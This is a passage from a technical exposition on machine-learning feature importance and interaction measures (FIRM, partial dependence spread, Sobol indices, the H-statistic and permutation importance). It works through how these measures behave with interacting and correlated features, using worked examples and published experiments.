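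The results for the SVM were less clear. Its largest raw weight was for $x_2$, while its highest FIRM was for "$x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$", which makes the formula true. But the SVM had not learned the formula properly, and gave a score of about 1.67 to the one combination that should be negative. Zien and colleagues concluded from the difference between the two versions that FIRM helps us understand the model rather than the problem.

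### Linear models with Gaussian features

FIRM also has an exact formula for a linear model $f(X) = b + \sum_k w_k X_k$ whose features are jointly normal with mean 0. Let $\Sigma_{jk}$ be the covariance of $X_j$ and $X_k$. If $X_j = t$, the mean of $X_k$ is $t\,\Sigma_{jk}/\Sigma_{jj}$, so

$$q_j(t) = b + \frac{t}{\Sigma_{jj}} \sum_k \Sigma_{jk} w_k.$$

This is a straight line. Multiplying its slope by the standard deviation of $X_j$, which is $\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}}$, gives

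$$Q_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}}} \sum_k \Sigma_{jk} w_k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q = D^{-1} \Sigma w$$

for all features at once, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations. The sum is the covariance between $X_j$ and the prediction, so $Q_j$ is the correlation between the two, multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictions.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives a closely related formula for brain imaging. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), the method computes $\Sigma w$, which is FIRM without dividing by each feature's standard deviation.

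In ordinary linear regression, least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so with enough data, the covariance of $X_j$ with the prediction equals its covariance with the real outcome $Y$. FIRM then ranks the features by their correlation with $Y$, and we could get the same ranking without fitting the regression. Zien and colleagues regard this kind of stability as an advantage, but the ranking doesn't show how the regression uses its features.

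### Approximations for other models

Zien and colleagues warn that computing FIRM exactly is generally infeasible because it requires the distribution of the features, and they suggest two approximations. The simpler one fits a straight line to the predictions as a function of $X_j$ and multiplies the size of its slope by the standard deviation of $X_j$. This approximation is exact for a two-valued feature, because a line can pass through the mean prediction at each of the two values.

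They used this method in a third simulation, with a linear SVM that separated two classes using three numeric features. The second feature carried most of the information and had the steepest line, while the third was pure noise and its line had only a small slope. They didn't report the SVM's raw weights, so we can't tell whether FIRM improved on them here.

The other approximation assumes Gaussian features, replaces the model with its tangent at the mean of the data, and applies the formula for linear models. The table compares both approximations with the exact FIRM for three functions of one Gaussian feature with mean 0 and variance 1.

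| Prediction function | Exact FIRM | Fitted line | Tangent at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X^2$ | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| $X^3$ | 3.87 | 3 | 0 |

Both approximations miss the symmetric U-shape of $X^2$, which falls on one side as much as it rises on the other. A model might predict high risk for both very low and very high body weight, and the fitted line could then be flat. The tangent also misses $X^3$, which is flat only near the mean. The score from the fitted line can never exceed the exact FIRM, so a large score is good evidence of a large FIRM, but the FIRM can be large even when the score is small.

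For an ordinary numeric feature, we can usually avoid both approximations by using the binning and sorting methods for existing datasets. These methods estimate the variance of the group means from observed rows, and they also work when features are correlated. Rare features are harder to handle this way. A particular seven-letter string occurs at a given position in only about one in 16,384 random sequences, so a sample of 5,000 will probably not contain it there. We then have to assume a distribution, as in the GATTACA test.

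### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model has two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and uses only the first, so that $w = (1, 0)$ and $f = X_1$. The PD curve of $X_2$ is flat, but cases with $X_2 = t$ have a mean $X_1$ of $0.9t$, so their mean prediction is also $0.9t$. The FIRM of $X_2$ is therefore 0.9, compared with 1 for $X_1$. The corresponding first-order indices are 0.81 and 1, which add up to 1.81.

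Zien and colleagues argue that this is desirable. They consider the lasso, a type of regression that sets many weights to zero. When two features are almost identical, the lasso tends to keep one of them more or less at random, whereas some other methods split the weight between them. These models make similar predictions, but their PD spreads are very different:

| Weights of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | FIRM | PD spread |
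|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A researcher who relied on the PD spread of the first model might discard $X_2$, even though it carries nearly the same information as $X_1$. FIRM identifies relevant features like $X_2$ even when the model doesn't use them.

Critics object that FIRM credits $X_2$ for an effect that only $X_1$ has. It also gives 0.9 to any other feature with the same correlation with $X_1$, even one that the model never received. Wilming and colleagues cite two 2020 papers that criticise conditional averaging. In one, Janzing and colleagues argued for marginal averages in SHAP, a method that divides individual predictions among the features. In the other, Grömping showed that plots of the conditional mean can be deceptive, especially for models with interactions.

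As before, the choice between the two averages depends on the question. Suppose a lender's model uses income, which is closely related to postcode, but not postcode itself. An auditor checking whether the model uses postcode needs the PD spread, because FIRM would wrongly suggest that it does. An auditor checking whether predicted scores differ between postcodes needs FIRM, because the PD spread would be zero even if one area had much lower scores than another. Whether crediting a feature the model doesn't use also helps scientists understand the data-generating process is a separate question.

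FIRM can also be zero for a feature that the model needs. Wilming and colleagues study an example in which one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the noise. The model subtracts the second from the first and recovers the signal perfectly. The second feature has a sloping PD curve, but the noise is unrelated to the signal, so the mean prediction is the same at every noise level and the feature's FIRM is zero. They also prove that its FIRM is zero when the noise in the two measurements is only partly correlated.

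They consider this an advantage of FIRM, because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the outcome. An engineer who maintains the system would probably disagree, because the predictions would get much worse if the second sensor broke, and FIRM would not have revealed this risk.

### Two measures called FIRM

The PD spread is also called FIRM, which makes published results harder to interpret. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, use the name for both the 2009 measure and the PD spread, which Greenwell and colleagues proposed in 2018. They start from the conditional expected score, drop the conditioning on $X_j = t$, and conclude that the two measures are equivalent. That step is valid for independent features, but in the example with $w = (1, 0)$, the 2009 measure is 0.9 for the second feature and the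 PD spread is 0.

The R package vip uses the name in the same way. Its help page, *vi_firm*, describes a "feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) approach" and cites the 2018 and 2019 papers but not the 2009 paper. The source code, *R/vi_firm.R*, computes the PD spread by default and the mean ICE spread on request, so the name covers three quantities in all.

Greenwell and Boehmke wrote in 2020 that a modified PD curve seemed reasonable for strongly dependent features, but that they had not given the idea much thought. The version of vip described here still uses the ordinary PD curve, so a feature that the model ignores gets a "firm" score of zero, however strongly it is correlated with the other features.

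## How can interactions between features be measured, and when are they missed?

The PD spread and FIRM leave out a feature's interactions, so we need other statistics to find them. Four common ones are the gap between a feature's total and first-order indices, the second-order index, Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, and a statistic that Greenwell and colleagues built from the PD spread. All four are zero for an additive model, but they can rank the same interactions in very different orders, and three of them can miss a strong interaction completely. We assume independent features throughout, so every interaction has its own variance component $V_A$.

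### Finding a feature's partners

The gap $T_j - S_j$ shows that $X_j$ interacts with something, but not with what. Take two models whose features are $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability:

$$f = X_1X_2 + X_3X_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g = X_1X_3 + X_2X_4.$$

In both models, every feature has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5, so the gaps between the two indices are identical. The second-order index $S_{jk}$ differs between the models. In $f$ it is 0.5 for the pairs $(X_1, X_2)$ and $(X_3, X_4)$, and in $g$ it is 0.5 for $(X_1, X_3)$ and $(X_2, X_4)$.

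### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the joint PD function $\mathrm{PD}_{jk}$, the average prediction when we set two features at once. If the features don't interact, this function is the sum of their two PD curves, once we subtract the mean from each. The H-statistic measures the departure from that sum:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2},$$

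where $i$ runs over the rows and all three functions have mean zero.

When the features are independent, the centred joint PD function is $f_j + f_k + f_{jk}$. Subtracting the two PD curves leaves only $f_{jk}$, and the three pieces are uncorrelated, so

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{V_{jk}}{V_j + V_k + V_{jk}}.$$

The second-order index has the same numerator as $H^2$, but its denominator is the total variance of the predictions. For $X_1$ and $X_3$ in the Ishigami function, the interaction is 44% of the pair's joint effect ($H^2$) and 24% of the total variance ($S_{13}$).

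Friedman and Popescu also define a version for one feature, $H_j^2$, as the share of the variance that remains after we subtract the PD curve of $X_j$ and the joint PD function of all the other features. The remainder consists of all the terms that involve $X_j$ and at least one other feature, so $H_j^2$ equals $T_j - S_j$ when the features are independent.

### Why H can rank irrelevant pairs first

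The denominator of $H_{jk}^2$ can be close to zero for irrelevant features, which a fitted model rarely ignores completely. Suppose two such features have main effects with variances of 0.0001 each and an interaction with a variance of 0.001. Then

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{0.001}{0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.001} = 0.83.$$

By comparison, the one real interaction in Friedman's 1991 test function, between $X_1$ and $X_2$, has a variance of about 1.78, nearly 1,800 times as large. But each of the two features also has a main effect with a variance of about 4.70, so the pair's $H^2$ is only 0.16.

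This probably explains a result that surprised Greenwell and colleagues. They fitted boosted trees to data from Friedman's function and computed H for the pairs among its ten features. The pairs $(X_8, X_9)$ and $(X_7, X_{10})$ had the highest values, although none of these four features affects the outcome, and H failed to detect the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Their own statistic ranked $(X_1, X_2)$ first. To compute it, we take the joint PD function, fix $X_k$ at a value $u$, and find the standard deviation $s_{j|k}(u)$ of the resulting curve for $X_j$. If the features don't interact, this spread is the same at every $u$. The statistic measures how much it varies, averaged over the two roles:

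$$G_{jk} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \operatorname{SD}\left[s_{j|k}(X_k)\right] + \operatorname{SD}\left[s_{k|j}(X_j)\right] \right).$$

$G_{jk}$ is in the units of the prediction, and nothing divides it. A tiny interaction between irrelevant features therefore gets a tiny score.

We can fix H the same way, by dropping the denominator. The R package hstats offers the square root of the average squared departure, which is $\sqrt{V_{jk}}$ for independent features. Its value is 0.03 for the irrelevant pair above and 1.33 for the real one. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variance of all the predictions instead, which gives the second-order index and ranks the pairs in the same order. They warned that a high H doesn't imply an influential interaction, and advised testing only features that matter to the model.

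Later experiments confirm that the denominator is the problem. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a random forest trained on 1,000 rows from Friedman's function. H found the real pair this time, but it was also high for many pairs of noise features. Most of these false high values disappeared in the unnormalised version. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, ranked pairs for boosted tree models on twelve functions with known interactions. On average, the top 15 pairs included 48% of the real pairs when ranked by $H^2$ and 88% when ranked by the numerator alone. Of the false pairs in the top 15 by $H^2$, 88% joined two irrelevant features.

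Gao and Sun also prove that the division makes $H^2$ rank the pair with the larger interaction lower exactly when that pair also has the larger ratio of main effects to interaction, $(V_j + V_k)/V_{jk}$. In one of their examples, a fitted model approaches $10X_1 + X_1X_2$ but keeps a spurious term $\varepsilon X_3X_4$. When the features take values $\pm 1$, the real pair has an $H^2$ of 1/101 and the spurious pair has an $H^2$ of 1, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes.

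H is still useful for measuring how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects, but not for ranking pairs by their influence on the predictions.

### Interactions that don't change the spread

Greenwell's statistic has a different weakness. It can miss an interaction that reverses the direction of a feature's effect without changing its size. Suppose $f = X_1X_2$, where both features are $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. All the variance comes from the interaction, so $S_{12}$ and $H_{12}^2$ are both 1. The curve for $X_1$ rises from $-1$ to $+1$ when $X_2 = +1$ and falls from $+1$ to $-1$ when $X_2 = -1$. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the same is true with the features swapped, so $G_{12}$ is 0.

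Main effects change the result. If we add $bX_1 + bX_2$ to the model, the interaction itself stays the same:

| $b$ | $\sqrt{V_{12}}$ | $H_{12}^2$ (here equal to $S_{12}$) | $G_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, criticise both H and Greenwell's statistic for this sensitivity to main effects. Only the unnormalised $\sqrt{V_{12}}$ is constant in the table.

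In less symmetrical cases, Greenwell's statistic may miss only half of the evidence. In the function from Goldstein and colleagues, $X_3$ only reverses the slope of $X_2$, so the spread of $X_2$ adds nothing to the statistic, but the spread of $X_3$ grows with the size of $X_2$. Palar and colleagues report 0.77 for this pair and 0 for the other two pairs, so the statistic still identifies the interacting pair.

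The standard deviation of the ICE spreads fails in the same way, as we saw earlier with $X_2$ in this function. Palar and colleagues recommend looking at the ICE curves themselves or their correlations with the PD curve. These correlations can reveal a reversal that the spreads miss, but not every interaction:

| Model | Spreads of the ICE curves for $X_1$ | Correlations with the PD curve |
|---|---|---|
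| $X_1X_2$ | 1 and 1 | undefined |
| $0.5X_1 + X_1X_2$ | 1.5 and 0.5 | $+1$ and $-1$ |
| $2X_1 + X_1X_2$ | 3 and 1 | $+1$ and $+1$ |

In the first model the PD curve is flat, so it has no correlation with anything. In the third model $X_2$ changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so the correlations are both 1 even though the spreads differ.

Palar and colleagues summarise the correlations by their standard deviation and take a value of zero to mean that there is no interaction. This isn't always right. Let $X_1$ be $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $X_2$ be $\pm 1$, and let

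$$f = X_1 + \left(X_1^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)X_2.$$

One ICE curve for $X_1$ bends upwards and the other downwards, but both have a spread of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.87 with the PD curve. Comparing the spreads or correlations of the two curves therefore misses the interaction, which makes up 25% of the variance. It can be detected from the average correlation, which is below 1, or from $T_1 - S_1$.

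### Interactions among three or more features

A statistic for pairs can completely miss an interaction among three or more features. In $f = X_1X_2X_3$, where each feature is $\pm 1$, averaging over any one feature gives 0, so the joint PD function of every pair is flat. All second-order indices and all values of Greenwell's statistic are zero, and $H_{jk}^2$ is 0 divided by 0, which becomes a ratio of two noise terms in a fitted model. Only the gap $T_j - S_j$, which is 1 for each feature, shows that the features interact.

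Friedman and Popescu define an analogous version of H for three features. For independent features, this statistic is $V_{jkl}$ divided by the sum of all seven variance components of the three features. Testing every pair and triple is difficult because there are so many. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

To reduce this number, Friedman and Popescu first compute $H_j$ for each feature, then look for the partners of features with high values, and test triples only when a feature has more than one partner. They tested this on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, of which eight mattered. $H_j$ correctly identified the five features that interact. The pairwise values for $X_1$ then showed interactions with $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the three-way statistic confirmed that all three act together. This worked because the three-way term was a product of positive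 factors, so part of its effect also appeared in the pairs. If the function were $X_1X_2X_3$ with features of $\pm 1$, $H_j$ would still identify the interacting features, but the pairwise step would find no partners.

Superset importance avoids this problem. For a set $A$, it adds up the variances of all the pieces that contain every feature in $A$:

$$\Upsilon_A^2 = \sum_{B \supseteq A} V_B.$$

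Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, credit the measure to a 2004 paper by Hooker and call it the full interaction effect, in contrast to the pure effect $V_A$. Their example is

$$f = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_1X_2 + X_1X_2X_3,$$

with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the five terms has a variance of 1. The pure interaction of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is 0, but their superset importance is 1, because of the three-way term. For $X_1$ and $X_2$ the two values are 1 and 2.

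We can estimate superset importance for a pair with four predictions per row. We take a row, draw new values $X_j'$ and $X_k'$, and compute

$$D = f(X_j, X_k) - f(X_j', X_k) - f(X_j, X_k') + f(X_j', X_k'),$$

with the other features held fixed. Any piece that lacks $X_j$ or $X_k$ cancels. The average of $D^2$ is $4\Upsilon_{jk}^2$, since each remaining piece has mean zero over both features. The pick-freeze design already provides three of the four predictions, so each pair needs one more hybrid matrix. With 50 features and 1,000 rows, that is 1,225,000 calls on top of the 52,000 for the first-order and total indices. If the result is zero, the two features don't interact at all, even as part of a larger set. If it isn't, we still have to find out which larger sets are involved.

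Fumagalli and colleagues found a case of this kind in a boosted tree model of Californian house prices. Median income had almost no main effect but a large full effect, mainly through higher-order interactions with latitude and longitude. These features are correlated, so the values aren't exact shares of variance.

Whether higher-order interactions matter in practice depends on the data. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) cites several studies in which main effects and pairs were enough for state-of-the-art accuracy on tabular data, but it found a large gap between additive models and neural networks in recognising birds in photographs. Higher-order terms can also produce only weak pairwise interactions. Gao and Sun counted 104 real pairs in ten standard test functions, including pairs that occur only inside a higher-order term. Forty of them had an interaction smaller than 2% of the spread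 of the function, and 38 of those 40 came from higher-order terms. For any fitted model, subtracting the sum of the first-order and second-order indices from 1 gives the share of the higher-order interactions.

### Splitting the data into regions

An interaction score for a pair of features doesn't show what the interaction looks like. REPID, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, divides the data into regions in which a chosen feature $X_j$ has nearly the same effect on the prediction for every row. It first shifts each ICE curve for $X_j$ to have mean zero, so that only the shapes matter. It then tries every split of the data on every other feature and keeps the one that brings the curves closest, in squared distance, to the average curve of their region. Repeating this within each region produces a decision tree, with a separate PD curve for each final region.

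Herbinger and colleagues prove that this squared distance depends only on the interactions of $X_j$. If the features are independent and the grid follows the distribution of $X_j$, the average distance before any split is $(T_j - S_j)\operatorname{Var} f(X)$. Each split therefore shows how much of the gap between $T_j$ and $S_j$ another feature can account for.

Their first example is

$$f = 0.2X_1 - 8X_2 + 8X_2\,\mathbf{1}[X_1 > 0] + 16X_2\,\mathbf{1}[X_3 = 0],$$

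where $X_1$ is positive half of the time and $X_3$ is 0 half of the time. The slope of $X_2$ is $-8$, 0, 8 or 16, each in a quarter of the cases, so the slopes have a variance of 80. Splitting on $X_3$ separates 8 and 16 from $-8$ and 0 and leaves a variance of 16 in each region, which removes 80% of the interaction. Splitting on $X_1$ would remove only 20%. The tree should therefore split on $X_3$ first and then on $X_1$, and within the four final regions all the ICE curves have the same shape.

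Because the tree is built one split at a time, it can miss interactions that no single split reduces. In $X_1X_2X_3$, the slope with respect to $X_1$ is $X_2X_3$. After a split on $X_2$, half of the slopes in each region are still $-1$ and half are $+1$, so the split seems useless. A second split on $X_3$ would remove the interaction completely, but the tree may stop growing before that split is made.

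### Telling interactions from noise

Fitted models contain some interaction between almost every pair of features, so we also need to know how large a score must be to matter. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that the H-statistic has no agreed thresholds for weak and strong interactions, and that it becomes less stable when computed on a random sample of the rows, as programs often do to save time.

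One way to compare interaction scores is to divide each score's value for interacting features by its value for non-interacting ones. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) reports ratios of 13.9 for H, 41.9 for a SHAP-based interaction score, and 1,952.7 for its own measure, localized CBFI. All three scores identified the interaction, and the last ratio is so large mainly because localized CBFI gave non-interacting features a value of just 0.0006. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, localized CBFI found the interacting pairs with a precision of 0.998 when the model was the true function. On fitted models, it came close to existing interaction scores but did not beat them.

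Friedman and Popescu proposed a test based on simulated data without interactions. We fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to create artificial outcomes, train the full model on them, and compute H again. Repeating this shows which values of H occur by chance. But Gao and Sun calculate that finding three interactions among 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 refits, or about five days of computing on their hardware, if we rank the real value among the simulated ones and correct for the number of pairs.

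Their alternative, LENS, needs only two models, trained on separate parts of the data. It removes the main effects from each pair's joint PD function in both models and checks whether the remaining pattern in the first model also appears in the second. It also requires the reproduced pattern to be at least 2% as large as the spread of the predictions. In simulations with 50 features and three real interactions, LENS with boosted trees returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs and took about four minutes per run. H with 100 refits and a normal approximation returned 74 pairs on average, more than 95% of them false. LENS misses weak interactions by design. On the ten test functions, it found 62% of all real pairs and 91% of those above the 2% threshold.

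Gao and Sun also applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies. The strongest interaction in the first model was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. This interaction came mostly from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand. The interaction between a car's age and the region ranked fifth of 36, so selecting interactions by strength alone could easily have included it, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

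## Why do the measures disagree when features are correlated?

The statistics in the previous section, and most of the results before them, assume independent features. In most datasets the features are correlated, and the PD spread, FIRM and the total index can then give completely different results for the same model, even one that just adds two features.

### A sum of two correlated features

Let

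$$f = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2,$$

where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The variance of the predictions is

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + 2\rho\beta_1\beta_2.$$

The PD curve of $X_1$ is $\beta_1 t$, because $X_2$ has mean 0 in the whole dataset, so the squared PD spread is $\beta_1^2$.

The earlier formula for linear models with Gaussian features gives a group mean of $(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)t$ at $X_1 = t$. The variance of this mean is $(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)^2$, which is both the square of FIRM and the numerator of $S_1$.

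For the total index, we hold $X_2$ fixed. $X_1$ then has variance $1 - \rho^2$, so the numerator of $T_1$ is $\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)$.

With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, both features have the same scores:

| | $\rho = -0.9$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.2 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Squared PD spread / variance | 5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| First-order index | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
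| Total index | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The measures differ because their numerators include different parts of the variance. The squared PD spread contains only the feature's own variance, which is 1. The numerator of the first-order index is $1 + 2\rho + \rho^2$, which adds the whole covariance term, $2\rho$, and the part of the other feature's variance that $X_1$ can predict, $\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$ this is $1 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 3.61$. The numerator of the total index is $1 - \rho^2 = 0.19$, which excludes the part of $X_1$'s variance that the other feature can predict.

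The case $\rho = 0.9$ is like adding the marks from two similar exam papers. We can predict the total quite precisely from the mark on one paper, so the first-order index is 0.95. Once we know that mark, the other adds little information, so the total index is 0.05.

Suppose $\rho = -0.9$, $X_1$ is income and $X_2$ is the negative of spending, so that $f$ is savings. People who earn more also spend more, so income alone is a poor predictor of savings, and its first-order index is 0.05. But knowing spending alone leaves 95% of the variance in savings, all of it due to income, so income's total index is 0.95. The PD spread measures how much savings would vary if we changed people's incomes without changing their spending, and its square is 5 times the variance of savings in the population.

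All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The PD spread measures how much the prediction would vary if we changed one feature alone. The first-order index measures how well we could guess the prediction from that feature alone. The total index measures how much accuracy we would lose in guessing the prediction if we removed that feature and kept the others. For an additive model, the three agree when the features are independent.

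### The variances no longer add up

If we build the functional ANOVA by averaging and subtracting, as before, the pieces of $X_1 + X_2$ are

$$f_1 = (1+\rho)X_1, \qquad f_2 = (1+\rho)X_2, \qquad f_{12} = -\rho(X_1 + X_2).$$

Hart and Gremaud (2018) use this example in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*. The construction produces an interaction term even though the function has no interaction. The pieces are also correlated with each other, so their variances don't add up to the variance of the predictions. At $\rho = 0.9$, the three pieces have 95%, 95% and 81% of that variance, or 271% in total.

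The shares sum to 1 if we use the covariance of each piece with the prediction instead of the piece's variance. The shares are then 0.95, 0.95 and $-0.9$. A negative share of variance is hard to interpret, but it explains how the total index can be smaller than the first-order index, since the total index here is $0.95 - 0.9 = 0.05$.

Monteiro and colleagues point out that the decomposition is no longer unique when features are dependent. We could equally well take $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the pieces, with no interaction. Each has a variance of 1, and the remaining 1.8 of the total variance of 3.8 comes from their covariance, which doesn't belong to either feature alone.

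The gap $T_j - S_j$ therefore stops being a test for interactions. In the additive model above it is 0.9 or $-0.9$, depending on the sign of the correlation. It can also be zero when there is a strong interaction. With a correlation of 0.5, the function

$$f = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$$

has a first-order index and a total index of exactly 0.5 for each feature, because the effects of the correlation and the interaction on the gap cancel.

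Comparing the PD spread with the root mean square of the ICE spreads still works as a test for interactions if we use the same weights for both. For $X_1 + X_2$, both quantities are 1 at every correlation because the ICE curves are parallel. But the comparison also responds to interactions at combinations of values that never occur in the data.

### Pick-freeze on correlated features

Standard software may not reveal any of this. If we draw the columns of the pick-freeze matrices independently, the first-order and total indices are both 0.5, whether the real correlation is 0.9 or $-0.9$. These are the right indices for a population with uncorrelated features.

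Drawing whole rows from the real data and then swapping columns is worse, because the features are correlated in the original rows but not in the hybrid rows. At $\rho = -0.9$, the first-order formula from Saltelli and colleagues gives 0.5 instead of 0.05, and Jansen's formula for the total index gives 5 instead of 0.95.

By the law of total variance, a total index can't exceed 1 under any distribution. Yet Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, report a total index above 1. They had fitted a small model's uncertain parameters to data, which left some parameters strongly correlated, and they say the index couldn't exceed 1 if the groups of parameters were independent. They estimate indices with pick-freeze, so swapping correlated columns is a likely cause.

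### The total index as an approximation error

Hart and Gremaud give the total index a meaning that doesn't depend on splitting up the variance. Suppose we want to approximate $f$ with a function $g$ that doesn't use the features in a set $A$. The smallest possible mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance, is the total index:

$$T_A = \min_g \frac{E\big[(f(X) - g(X_{-A}))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

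As with independent features, the best $g$ is $E[f(X) \mid X_{-A}]$, and Hart and Gremaud prove that the result holds for dependent features too.

A small total index does not mean that we can fix the feature at its mean. At $\rho = 0.9$, replacing $X_1$ with its mean, 0, gives an error of $1/3.8 = 0.26$. Replacing it with $0.9X_2$, our best guess from the other feature, gives the minimum error of 0.05. At $\rho = -0.9$, replacing $X_1$ with 0 gives an error of 5, and replacing it with the best guess, now $-0.9X_2$, gives 0.95. An error of 5 is much worse than the error of 1 we would get by always predicting the model's mean output.

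We also can't remove several features together just because each has a small total index. At $\rho = 0.9$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a total index of 0.05, but their joint total index is 1 because no features remain if we remove both. With independent features, the joint index is at most the sum of the separate ones. An analyst who drops correlated features should either drop one at a time and recompute the indices after each, or compute the joint index of all the features to be dropped.

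Cho and Joseph note that when two features have a correlation of 1, both total indices are zero because each feature determines the other. A total index of zero then no longer proves that the model ignores a feature. A feature the model ignores still has a total index of zero, but its first-order index can be large, as we saw with FIRM.

### Predictions where there are no data

So far we have known $f$ everywhere. A fitted model also gives predictions everywhere, but its training data cover only some regions, and marginal averaging can evaluate the model far outside them.

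With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is less than 1.34 in 99.7% of real cases. If we pair values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ at random, as a PD curve does, the difference is larger than that in about 34% of the pairs. So about a third of the predictions that the curve averages are for cases that hardly ever occur.

Some combinations of feature values are logically impossible. Mase and colleagues mention people who graduated from high school before they were born, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. Features computed from other features also cause this problem. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, where one feature is the density of light in an image, calculated from the image's brightness, width and length. Changing the density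 alone produces a record in which the density no longer matches those three values.

### Experiments with fitted models

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019, journal version 2021), studied how such predictions affect importance scores. They simulated 2,000 rows from a linear function of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The coefficients were 1 for $X_1$ to $X_5$, 0 for $X_6$, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the other four. Only $X_1$ and $X_2$ were correlated, with $\rho = 0.9$.

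They scored each feature by permutation importance, which is the increase in a model's prediction error when we shuffle that feature's values among the rows. Like computing a PD curve, shuffling combines a feature's values with values of the other features from different rows. Since $X_1$ to $X_5$ have equal coefficients, they should get about the same score. Linear models did rank them about equally, but random forests and neural networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ too high.

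Hooker and colleagues fitted models to data from $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, with a second feature, $X_2$, that was strongly correlated with $X_1$ but had no effect on $Y$. Near the real data, a tree in a random forest can split on either feature and predict almost equally well. Away from the data, trees that split on $X_1$ give different predictions from trees that split on $X_2$. The forest averages these predictions, so its output there depends on both features and $X_2$ appears to matter.

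This doesn't explain why both features scored too high in the main experiment, where they had equal effects. The paper adds that correlation strengthens the two features' combined signal, so the trees split on them more often. Neural networks can inflate importance for a different reason. Across 100 networks trained on such data, predictions varied much more away from the data than near it, and these fluctuations increase a feature's apparent importance. ICE curves for both kinds of model followed the true relationship fairly well where there were data, but could depart from it elsewhere. The PD spread has the same weakness because it averages whole ICE curves, including the parts away from the data.

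Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the main experiment 50 times. If we shuffle $X_1$ freely, its score should be 0.167, whatever the correlation. If we draw its new values from their distribution given the other features, the correct score falls to 0.033 at $\rho = 0.9$. With free shuffling, the scores from the linear model and the neural network stayed close to 0.167, while the forest's score rose.

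The value 0.033 answers the conditional question, but Borgonovo and colleagues treat it as the true value and so count all three models' scores as too high. For the marginal question, the scores from the linear model and the neural network were about right, and only the forest's increase suggests extrapolation error. The neural network did better here than in the original experiment, so the size of the error seems to depend on the details of the model and its training.

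The same caution applies to *TRIP* (2025). In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher with free shuffling than with conditional shuffling, and *TRIP* attributes the difference to extrapolation. Extrapolation may well contribute, but the difference alone doesn't show this. In $X_1 + X_2$ with $\rho = 0.9$, the two methods differ by a factor of about five even though we know the function exactly, so there is no extrapolation error.

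On real data, changing feature values without regard to the other features can produce absurd predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 on test data. Freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots increased the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the new values to plausible ones, the increase was 0.72. For one home worth \$8,800, mixing in feature values from elsewhere gave a predicted price of about minus \$1 million.

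The random forest was much less affected on these data, although it had the largest error in the simulation. This is probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range, while a regression with products of features can. This limits the size of a forest's errors, but forests can still credit the wrong feature, as they did in the simulations.

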